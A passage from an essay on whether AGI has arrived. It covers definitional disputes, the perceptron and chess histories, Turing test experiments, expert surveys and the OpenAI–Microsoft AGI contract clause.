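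Psychologists define general intelligence by correlations between abilities, and AI met that definition some time ago. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer concludes that AI models show general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms". But these correlations are measured across a group of models, so they cannot show whether Astra in particular is intelligent.

Aguilera Briones examined the claim that existing systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and found a similar spread of answers using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held up only under definitions based on performance. It failed under those based on levels, on a profile of human abilities, or on learning efficiency, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions because nobody had measured how far AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones alone chose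 and scored the definitions, so another assessor might score some of them differently.

The computer scientist Paul Rosenbloom thinks people who define intelligence are often defining different things. *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings* (Rosenbloom, 2026) distinguishes acting rationally here and now, improving over a lifetime, and having the full range of a mind's capacities, including feelings, language and a social life. A model could excel at the first and have little of the others. That would explain much of the disagreement in the table, though some of the gaps exist because nobody has run the tests.

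### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a test for how much of a dispute is about a word. Both sides must stop using the word and try to state something they still disagree about. If they can, the dispute is more than verbal.

In an example from William James, a squirrel clings to a tree while a man walks around the tree, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Two people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. If they stop using the words "go round", one can say that the man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, and the other can say that he never gets behind it. Each accepts the other's statement, so they have nothing left to argue about.

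In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had an argument that looks a lot like this one. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. He said that people are terrible at chess, for example, compared with machines. Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused *general* with *universal* intelligence. He argued that brains are general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything computable.

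Most of the quarrel between LeCun and Hassabis was over words. Without the words "general" and "intelligence", LeCun's claim is that people do badly at many things a machine can do well. Hassabis accepts this, and grants that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He argues that people can learn an enormous variety of things, and that they evolved to hunt and gather but went on to invent chess and the 747. LeCun would hardly deny that they invented these things.

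LeCun and Hassabis disagree about how to build a machine that can do what people do. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that LeCun thought training language models would never produce one, while Hassabis expected human-level AI in five to ten years, perhaps after one or two more breakthroughs. They can state that disagreement without the word "intelligence", by naming abilities such as planning in the physical world and saying which kind of training will produce them. Their views are also closer than the insults suggest, because both think today's models lack something important.

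The test gives a different result for Huang's post that "AGI has arrived". Without the term "AGI", the post makes no claim that anyone could accept or reject. Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Huang would have to say what he thought Astra could do before the two men could have even a verbal dispute.

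Marcus had already described what he was looking for without using the word "intelligence". He and Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of reliable code from a layperson's description, writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, making a discovery worthy of a Nobel, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI systems have already done this last task for some very hard proofs.

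Forrester, a consultancy, complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence and that Marcus has changed his standard. Marcus had helped develop the ten-ability definition before turning to this list. The complaint is fair if the tasks are meant to define AGI, since nearly everyone would fail the hardest ones. But the tasks are a good substitute for the word, because Huang and Marcus could each predict which ones Astra will complete.

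The exchange in *Nature* between Chen and colleagues and Marcus and his co-authors is also about more than a word. Without using "intelligence", the two sides could still disagree about whether a model that excels in exams will cope with unfamiliar work. Evidence such as Astra's misreading of its own failed runs at Epoch bears on that question. Part of Tim Maudlin's objection about the look-up table can also be stated without the word. He could predict that a system that produces its answers differently from a person will fail where no person would.

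Chalmers accepts that his method may not work for every word, because some concepts are too basic to replace with simpler ones. A critic might concede everything about Astra's behaviour but still insist that it doesn't *understand*. If we ban the word "understand", the critic may switch to "grasp the meaning", then to "be conscious". Eventually both sides may be left with a word that neither can explain, and no way to tell whether they mean the same thing by it.

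### Why argue over a word?

Chen and colleagues and their critics might keep arguing over the word "intelligence" even if they could describe Astra in other terms. The philosopher W. B. Gallie explained in 1956 why people often hold on to a disputed word. He imagined a game whose champions are the team that plays best, with no points or referee to decide which team that is. Some supporters admire speed and others strength, so each group claims the title for its own side and tries to win the others over. Gallie thought that concepts such as art and democracy work like this, and called them *essentially contested*.

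Gallie required such a concept to be a term of praise for something with several parts, which people can rank differently. Its use must be open to revision as circumstances change. People who use it in rival ways must also know that others dispute their use, and must trace their own use back to an example they all respect.

"Intelligence" meets most of these conditions. Calling something intelligent is usually a compliment, and Chollet puts quick learning first, while OpenAI's charter puts useful work first. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the rivals share an example of intelligence. People are the obvious candidate, since almost everyone in the dispute measures machines against them. Even LeCun, who denies that human intelligence is general, wants to build machines that match it.

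If Gallie's account fits, more evidence about what models can do won't by itself end the argument over the word. Gallie still thought such arguments could be worthwhile, because rivals who have to defend their standards may improve them. But he was writing about words with long traditions behind them. "AGI" is only a few decades old and began as a technical term, so researchers could in principle agree on a meaning, as they have for many other terms. This is difficult because "AGI" includes "intelligence", an older word whose meaning they do not control.

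People who argue in this way may be engaged in what David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call a *metalinguistic negotiation*. This is an argument about how people ought to use a word that the speakers conduct by simply using it. In one of their examples, two sports commentators agree completely about how fast the racehorse Secretariat ran but argue about whether he was an athlete. If one uses "athlete" only for humans and the other doesn't, each is right in their own sense, but they still disagree about whether a horse deserves the honours that go with the word.

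The meaning of "AGI" also has practical consequences, including for clauses in business contracts. When Marcus accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", he was partly objecting to who was deciding how the word would be used. A purely verbal dispute should end once both sides notice that they use the word differently, but here noticing the difference can give them a reason to keep negotiating over which use prevails.

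### Pluto and the continents

Weber and Garwin didn't have this problem. They disagreed about whether gravitational waves had shaken Weber's bars, but both took the meaning of "gravitational wave" from the same theory. Wegener and Jeffreys both understood what it would mean for South America to have once been joined to Africa. In the cold fusion dispute, everyone initially expected fusion to produce neutrons, and the argument became harder to settle only when believers proposed a kind of fusion that didn't produce them.

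The dispute over Pluto may be a better comparison. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, an icy body about the same size as Pluto and even farther from the Sun. If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to see why Eris wasn't. Astronomers agreed on the relevant facts about Pluto and only had to decide what to call it.

The International Astronomical Union first considered a definition that would have given the solar system twelve planets, with more likely to follow. On 24 August 2006, its members in Prague voted for a stricter one. A planet must orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto shares its region with many other icy objects, so it became a dwarf planet.

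Only 424 of roughly 9,000 members voted. Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, objected that Earth and Jupiter share their orbits with asteroids too. Some planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet because they study what worlds are made of, and Pluto has mountains, glaciers and an atmosphere. Someone who studies orbits has good reason to separate Pluto from Neptune, but a geologist may find a category that includes both more useful.

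The vote changed textbooks and official lists almost at once, because anyone could apply the new definition to Pluto using facts already known. A vote on AGI would not work so well, because disagreement about the word is only one of the obstacles. Even if everyone accepted OpenAI's definition, they couldn't tell whether Astra met it, because nobody has compared Astra with people across most kinds of paid work.

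### Fix the definition, or drop the term?

Aguilera Briones thinks institutions should settle which definition they are using before they judge whether AGI has arrived. They would score each candidate definition on how well it suits public decisions, then examine who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies and checks the results, and who may revise it. A company could still propose a definition, but a regulator would treat it as warily as a safety standard written by the firm it applied to.

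Fixing a definition of AGI first would help with a law or a contract, where people need a clear rule even if it isn't the best possible account of intelligence. It is riskier as advice to scientists. Ancient Greek astronomers counted the Sun and Moon as planets but not the Earth, and their successors changed the list only after accepting that the Earth goes round the Sun. If astronomers had refused to argue about Copernicus until they agreed on the meaning of "planet", they would have settled on the wrong meaning. A fixed definition of AGI would also give companies a target to train for, much as public benchmarks have.

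Rosenbloom offers a more modest way to fix a definition. Researchers would agree on the features that every definition needs and treat the rest as a map of open choices. He tentatively proposes *adaptivity* as the common core of intelligence. That may be right, but adaptivity is too broad to settle much, since dogs adapt and, to a small degree, so do thermostats. He also admits that he relied on existing definitions and his own judgement, without formally consulting other researchers. His map would at least help people notice when they are defending different choices on it.

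Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want the field to give up AGI as its guiding aim. They argue that the term makes people think they share a goal when they don't, and that it encourages claims too vague to refute. They list eight things researchers have meant by "generality" alone, including variety of tasks, variety of data and success on unfamiliar problems. They also object that a definition like OpenAI's implicitly makes economic value the purpose of research. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities.

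A defender of the goal could reply that specific targets allowed developers to build skill without generality, and that Chollet designed his puzzles for this reason. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical of this example because the puzzles became another contest for companies to win. But Astra's results on them changed what ARC Prize thought language models could do. If researchers do need a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is a worthy aim but would be even harder to measure than intelligence.

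Dropping the term would also leave LeCun and Hassabis with much the same disagreement about what to build, and it would do little to stop other people from using the term. Sam Altman dismissed it, but his own company's president still announced an AGI era. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that in November the business professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Adding "jagged" at least warns readers that the model is much better at some things than others, but they still need to know which.

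## How did earlier disputes about machine intelligence end?

People have argued about machine intelligence since the 1950s without agreeing on what "intelligence" means, but some of those arguments ended anyway. One of the earliest was about the predecessors of today's language models.

### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research introduced reporters to the *perceptron*, an early neural network. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had designed it to learn from examples. Mikel Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) quotes the New York Times as reporting that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a computer simulating a perceptron identified whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and was correct for 97 of 100 squares. It could not have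 distinguished squares from triangles scattered over the same field, because it compared images by how much they overlapped. Rosenblatt complained that the newspapers had behaved like "happy bloodhounds", though he also wrote that the perceptron was the first machine capable of original ideas.

Rosenblatt's main opponents worked on *symbolic AI*, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had been at school with Rosenblatt, argued with him at conferences. In the 1960s Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert set out to prove what perceptrons could not do, and published the results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. Papert later acknowledged that they had partly wanted to stop neural networks from absorbing research money.

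The simplest perceptron has two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), and one output unit. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. Learning consists of adjusting the weights and the threshold. If both weights are 1 and *t* is 1.5, the unit switches on only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". Suppose it should instead compute "exclusive or" (XOR), switching on when exactly one input is on. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ then have to meet four conditions:

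| Inputs on | Output should be | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Off | 0 ≤ *t* |
| First only | On | *w*₁ > *t* |
| Second only | On | *w*₂ > *t* |
| Both | Off | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

The two middle conditions imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, the sum is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training can't find them.

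Adding a *hidden unit* between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. With input weights of 1 and an output threshold of 0.5, one active input gives a total of 1, which switches the output on, while two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which leaves it off.

Rosenblatt's larger machines had a grid of light sensors and a layer of units that each looked at some of the sensors, but only the connections from those units to the output could learn. Minsky and Papert showed that such a machine can't tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even unless at least one unit looks at the entire grid. It also can't tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each unit sees only a small area. Some broken figures would be joined by a small change at either the left end or the right end, but would stay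 broken if both changes were made. To get these right, the machine's total must rise above the threshold after either change alone. Since no unit sees both ends, making both changes raises the total further, and the machine wrongly reports a connected figure. This is the XOR problem on a larger scale. An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970 that the tasks simple perceptrons couldn't do were ones people can't do at a glance either. For example, nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. Block also objected that Minsky and Papert had mistaken the simple perceptron, a "temporary handhold", for the finished structure, since Rosenblatt's group was already studying networks with more layers.

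Minsky and Papert had proved nothing general about learning in multilayer networks. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and acknowledged that someone might still find a powerful learning theorem. Researchers already knew that networks with hidden units could compute XOR, but they didn't know how to train them because they had no good way to work out how much each hidden unit contributed to an error in the output.

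### A closed question reopens

Most AI researchers nevertheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, and that "our book put a stop to those". Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants, found that researchers had been leaving the field for years before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had failed to train networks with several layers and moved on to antennas and telephone lines. A group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its funding in 1966, hired one of Minsky's students and built a robot that ran on symbolic AI. The Pentagon's research agency ARPA, which by one estimate supplied about 75% of American AI funding from 1964 to 1974, backed symbolic AI. Rosenblatt couldn't get money for a large machine, and he died in a boating accident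 in 1971.

In McMullin's terms, this dispute ended in more than one way. The theorems resolved the question about a single learning layer, since Block could dispute their importance but not their truth. On networks with more layers, funding decisions imposed a closure, and discouraged researchers contributed to it by abandoning the subject. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the official story, in which Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks had no future, was a product of symbolic AI's rise as an institution. That seems right, though the failure to train deeper networks was a real technical problem that would have discouraged researchers even without Minsky's criticism.

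In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a solution, *back-propagation*. Rosenblatt had used a similar name for a rougher idea in 1962, and Paul Werbos had proposed an equivalent method in the 1970s without attracting much interest. The old units switched abruptly between off and on, so a small change to a weight usually had no effect and gave no clue about which way to adjust it. Rumelhart and his colleagues used units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The network could then pass its errors backwards from the output units to the hidden ones:

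error of hidden unit *j* = *o*ⱼ(1 − *o*ⱼ) × Σ (error of output unit *k* × weight from *j* to *k*), summed over every output unit *k*.

Here *o*ⱼ is the hidden unit's output. A hidden unit receives a larger share of the error if it is strongly connected to output units that were badly wrong. Once every unit has its share, the computer adjusts all the weights slightly and tries the next example.

Rumelhart and his colleagues wrote that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge. Minsky and Papert disagreed in 1988, pointing out that the method isn't guaranteed to find a solution and warning that such methods deteriorate on larger problems. By then researchers were returning to the field in large numbers. A meeting in 1985 had drawn 60 people, and one in San Diego in 1987 drew 1,500. At a meeting in Utah in 1986, a speaker cited Widrow's work from 1963, and Widrow had to introduce himself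 because nobody had recognised him.

Today's language models are many-layered networks trained by back-propagation. The "sterile" extension proved very productive, and the warning about larger problems was also wrong, although it took decades and vastly more data and computing power to show this. The perceptron case is a good reason to distrust any unproven forecast that an approach is a dead end, including forecasts about language models. But it doesn't show that neglected approaches usually recover, and in 1970 Rosenblatt's supporters could offer a sponsor only their own hunch against Minsky's.

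### Chess

Early AI researchers expected a great deal from chess. Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The Computer History Museum traces this attitude to a Western philosophical tradition that ranks logic and mathematics above bodily, emotional and social skills. Claude Shannon was more careful, writing in *Programming a computer for playing chess* (1950) that solving the problem of machine chess would force people either to admit that machines could think or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

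The historian Nathan Ensmenger describes what happened next in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011). (*Drosophila* is the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments.) A computer can't examine every possible chess game. A typical master game has 84 turns with about 38 legal moves at each, which allows about 38⁸⁴ sequences, a number with 133 digits. Programs instead look a few moves ahead, score the positions they reach, and choose the move that leads to the best score if the opponent plays its best replies. With this method, called *minimax*, they play steadily better as hardware gets faster.

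In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won its match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who resigned the sixth and last game after 19 moves. The machine, which IBM took apart soon afterwards, had 480 chips built for chess and examined 200 million positions a second.

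Deep Blue's match against Garry Kasparov settled whether a computer could beat the best human player, but few people concluded that the machine was intelligent. In 1996, after an earlier version won a single game against Kasparov, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said, "I used to think chess required thought". He had come to believe that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as a plane flies without flapping its wings. John McCarthy, who had helped found both AI and computer chess, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on breeding fruit flies to race. Psychologists had found that human players seldom calculate far ahead and rely much more on recognising patterns, so researchers had learned little from the programs about how people think.

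Chess then faded as a test of intelligence, though nobody formally withdrew it. Researchers had settled whether a computer could beat the best human players, but they abandoned the question Simon had cared about. Some turned to Go, which has far too many possible moves for the methods that won at chess. Ensmenger wrote that the best Go programs were still only as good as a strong amateur. Within five years, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to defeat the champion Lee Sedol.

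### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an *imitation game*. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen describe the first experiment in which a machine clearly won this three-party version. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Bergen who co-wrote the argument in *Nature*.)

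Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online research service. Interrogators had five minutes to chat with a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen, then had to choose the human. A player guessing at random would choose the machine half the time. The experiment covered 1,023 games and gave these results:

| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
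|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

ELIZA was a control. If interrogators had been careless or guessing, they would have chosen it as the human about half the time too. The persona was a set of instructions to behave like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, writes very short messages, uses some slang and doesn't know much about the world. Without it, GPT-4.5 usually lost.

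Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited a player's writing style to explain their choices. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they noticed that a player didn't know something an AI system should know. GPT-4.5 therefore won partly by hiding abilities that Turing would have expected a machine to need. Jones and Bergen deny that it won by tricks alone, since it had to seem more human than a real person to win a game. But if interrogators judge mostly by style, a model can win on style. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness and only indirect evidence of intelligence.

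People doubted that the Turing test measured intelligence before any model passed it. Philosophers had objected since the 1960s that people too readily see minds in simple machines. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) mentioned the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence". A year later, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) reported results from a simpler version, where the interrogator talks to one player at a time. Interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real humans for human 67% of the time. By 2025, many of the people whom a model's success might have persuaded no longer considered the test decisive.

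The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, adds that there is no single Turing test to pass. The judge could be an ordinary person having a friendly chat or an expert looking for weaknesses. Jones and Bergen used ordinary people for five minutes, so a sceptic can always ask for experts and a longer conversation. Turing had predicted that by 2000 "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed enough for people to speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport thinks the use of words has changed, since people now treat chatbots as if they were intelligent, but that educated opinion has not.

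Jones and Bergen resolved a narrow question about short conversations with laypeople. People have mostly abandoned the Turing test as a way of deciding whether machines think, and they began doing so well before GPT-4.5 passed it.

### Are sceptics moving the goalposts?

Proponents say that in these cases, people said a task took intelligence until a machine could do it, then decided it didn't and named another task. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the line between machine and human with every advance, including those in chess, Go and chatbots. If sceptics respond to every success this way, no success can count as evidence of intelligence, and there is no point in building what they ask for.

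Sceptics can reply that a test is only an indirect sign of the ability they care about, and that sometimes nobody can tell how indirect until a machine passes. Chess illustrates Mitchell's point that a machine can have one skill without the others that accompany it in people. Everyone who played chess well could also hold a conversation, but Deep Blue could only play chess. It was reasonable to drop chess as a test once Deep Blue had shown how little it revealed about a machine's other abilities.

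Proponents have changed their criteria too, by loosening them. In 1958 Newell and Simon insisted that a chess program should make good moves for the right reasons, by imitating human thought. Ensmenger describes how researchers dropped this condition once they found their programs could win tournaments without it.

Two questions help to distinguish a critic who has learned that a test was flawed from one who is making an excuse. Did the critic give the reason for rejecting the test before a machine passed it? If not, does the reason imply that the machine will fail at something else that a person who passed could do? If the answer to both is no, the critic has moved the goalposts. An objection made in advance may still be bad, but the critic has not changed position. The second question applies Lakatos's distinction to tests by checking whether the revised view predicts anything new.

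Critics of Deep Blue generally do well on these questions. Anyone who had held to Newell and Simon's condition since 1958 could reject the victory without changing their mind. Hofstadter had to change his, because he had predicted in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. But he openly admitted his mistake, and his new view that chess can bypass thought implied that a champion program might be useless at everything else, as Deep Blue was. Someone who said in 1997 only that the machine was "just calculating" would fail the second question, because that is true of every computer program and gives no reason to expect any particular failure.

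Critics could discount Deep Blue's success at chess by pointing to other things it obviously couldn't do. That is harder with language models, because Astra can hold a conversation, write software and help with new mathematics. A critic who dismisses its results now has to say what it will fail at, as Toby Walsh did when he bet his hat that it would fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. ARC Prize also isn't moving the goalposts when it replaces one version of its benchmark with the next, because it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It would be fair to accuse someone of moving the goalposts if they had called such a score decisive and now rejected it without naming anything that Astra can't do.

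## Who would have to agree, and what do they stand to gain or lose?

To decide whether a critic had a good reason to drop a test, people need judges whom both sides accept. Harry Collins calls such a group a *core set*. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) define it as the scientists deeply involved in experiments or theory that bear directly on a dispute, often only about a dozen people. In the dispute over Joseph Weber's bars, these were physicists with detectors or special theoretical knowledge, and nobody thought that outsiders such as chemists or newspaper editors should help decide what the bars had detected.

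Scientists sometimes argue about who belongs to the core set, since excluding an opponent is one way to win. Some sociologists conclude that nobody can identify the real experts until a dispute is over. Collins and Evans call this the "expert's regress", after the experimenters' regress, and reply that governments can't wait that long. They think people can recognise experts by their relevant experience before anyone knows who is right.

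### Certainty grows with distance

In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins says that in science, as in love, "distance lends enchantment". The farther people are from the research, the more decisively right or wrong it looks to them. Members of the core set keep hearing each other's objections, so they are slow to become certain. Scientists in neighbouring fields learn about the dispute from summaries that omit most of the objections. People who use the results also tend to need a yes or no. A government agency has to decide whether to fund cold fusion research, and once it decides, specialists find the remaining doubts harder to sustain.

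Collins's observation that people far from the research are more certain about it seems to fit September 2026, when OpenAI's Greg Brockman hedged about AGI and Jensen Huang, who sells the chips, did not. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas works at Google, which builds language models, and he is sure that AGI arrived years ago. Testing the observation properly would require knowing who is close to the research and who is far from it, and people disagree about that too.

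Machine learning researchers know how to build and train the models, and a company's staff can see training data and unreleased systems that outsiders can't. But whether a model is intelligent is also a question for other fields. Cognitive scientists study the human abilities that people compare models with. Psychometricians, who measure mental abilities, know how easily a test score can mislead. Philosophers such as Tim Maudlin examine whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

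None of these groups has persuaded the others to accept its verdict. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that AI developers define intelligence in ways that suit their benchmarks or products. They also point out that psychologists and neuroscientists have studied human intelligence for generations without agreeing on what it is, so letting them decide might not produce an answer either.

The public is also much closer to this dispute than it was to Weber's, because anyone can talk to a chatbot and form an opinion about it. Hardly anyone outside physics had an opinion about Weber's aluminium bars. Collins and Evans warn that people expect science to look settled, and lose confidence when they see specialists arguing and changing their minds.

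### What surveys of experts have found

Without a core set, people often cite surveys. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report by a panel of 24 researchers, along with a survey of its community. The survey received 475 responses, 67% from people based mainly at universities and 19% from corporate researchers (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth of respondents were students.

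In the survey, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, as Teun van der Weij noted in a forum post. According to The Decoder, the panel itself thought current systems were weak at long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked a human-like memory for events.

The 76% may include experts who regard language models as great progress rather than a dead end, since someone who thought the models needed one more invention to become AGI could still answer "very unlikely". Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about (just over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body), so the results for a topic may overrepresent people with strong views on it. The survey is also from well before Astra.

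Researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. Aguilera Briones reports that the researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI.

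A newer survey asked experts to predict their own agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how, in April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel how likely it was that more than half of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and
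- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert put the chance that the panel would agree this century at 80%. If it does agree, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. So even when given a definition, the typical expert saw a one-in-five chance of no agreement this century. The answers don't show whether an expert doubts that such a system will exist or expects one but thinks colleagues won't admit it. The definition also isn't entirely fixed, because a footnote in the same article describes AGI as outperforming the *top* human at most non-physical work.

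The panel may also be too cautious. The institute asked how long a software task an AI system could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours.

The institute's earlier work contains an extreme example of how wording affects answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100. Respondents asked for a percentage gave a median answer of 5%. When the question asked for odds of one in some number, and listed the odds of other events for comparison, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

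*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. They could hold that view without thinking the systems are generally intelligent, since a narrow system can also be dangerous.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, billions of dollars for OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's rule that such a system would fall outside Microsoft's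 licences. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026) explains that OpenAI made this rule because it had promised that AGI would benefit all of humanity. Investors could make money until AGI arrived, but no company should own it afterwards.

This left one party to the contract to apply a very loose definition. A 2023 agreement, which the press uncovered the following year, added a profit threshold. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could earn the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is much easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but a narrow system that sold advertising very well might meet the threshold, while a general one with cheap competitors might not.

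In October 2025 the companies tried a procedure. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel's verdict would have had these consequences:

| Microsoft's right | What would happen to it |
|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | End with AGI |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | End once the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period |
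| Access to confidential research methods | End once the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first |
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Continue until 2032, even for models built after AGI |

This was an attempt at what Tom Beauchamp calls procedural closure. But the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, which left its criteria unclear, according to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*. The choice of members might well have determined the verdict, since an economist and a cognitive scientist could reasonably look for different things. Microsoft's interests were also mixed. It would have lost income if the panel had decided that AGI had arrived, but it owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

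OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later the companies dropped both. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would be non-exclusive and run until 2032, and that OpenAI would share revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

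The two companies were free to define AGI however they liked and had good reason to do it well, but they tried a board's judgment, a profit figure and a panel before settling for calendar dates. This suggests that the concept is hard to define in a usable way. Nobody had used the procedure, so we can't infer from its removal whether AGI exists or whether a panel could have settled the matter. Microsoft cited greater predictability as a reason for the change. There was also commercial pressure. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted at disputing their deal. Huxiu declines to infer any hidden motive from the timing, which seems wise, since Microsoft might have wanted the clause gone because it thought AGI was close, and OpenAI might have wanted it gone because it expected a panel to say no.

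The change did make it easier to talk about AGI. Huxiu reports that Brockman said at his September briefing that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement. As recently as March, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel and put Microsoft's income at risk. Even then, the panel's verdict would have bound only the two companies, and Gary Marcus would have had no more reason to accept it than Irving Bieber had to accept the psychiatrists' vote.

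### Money, laws and reputations

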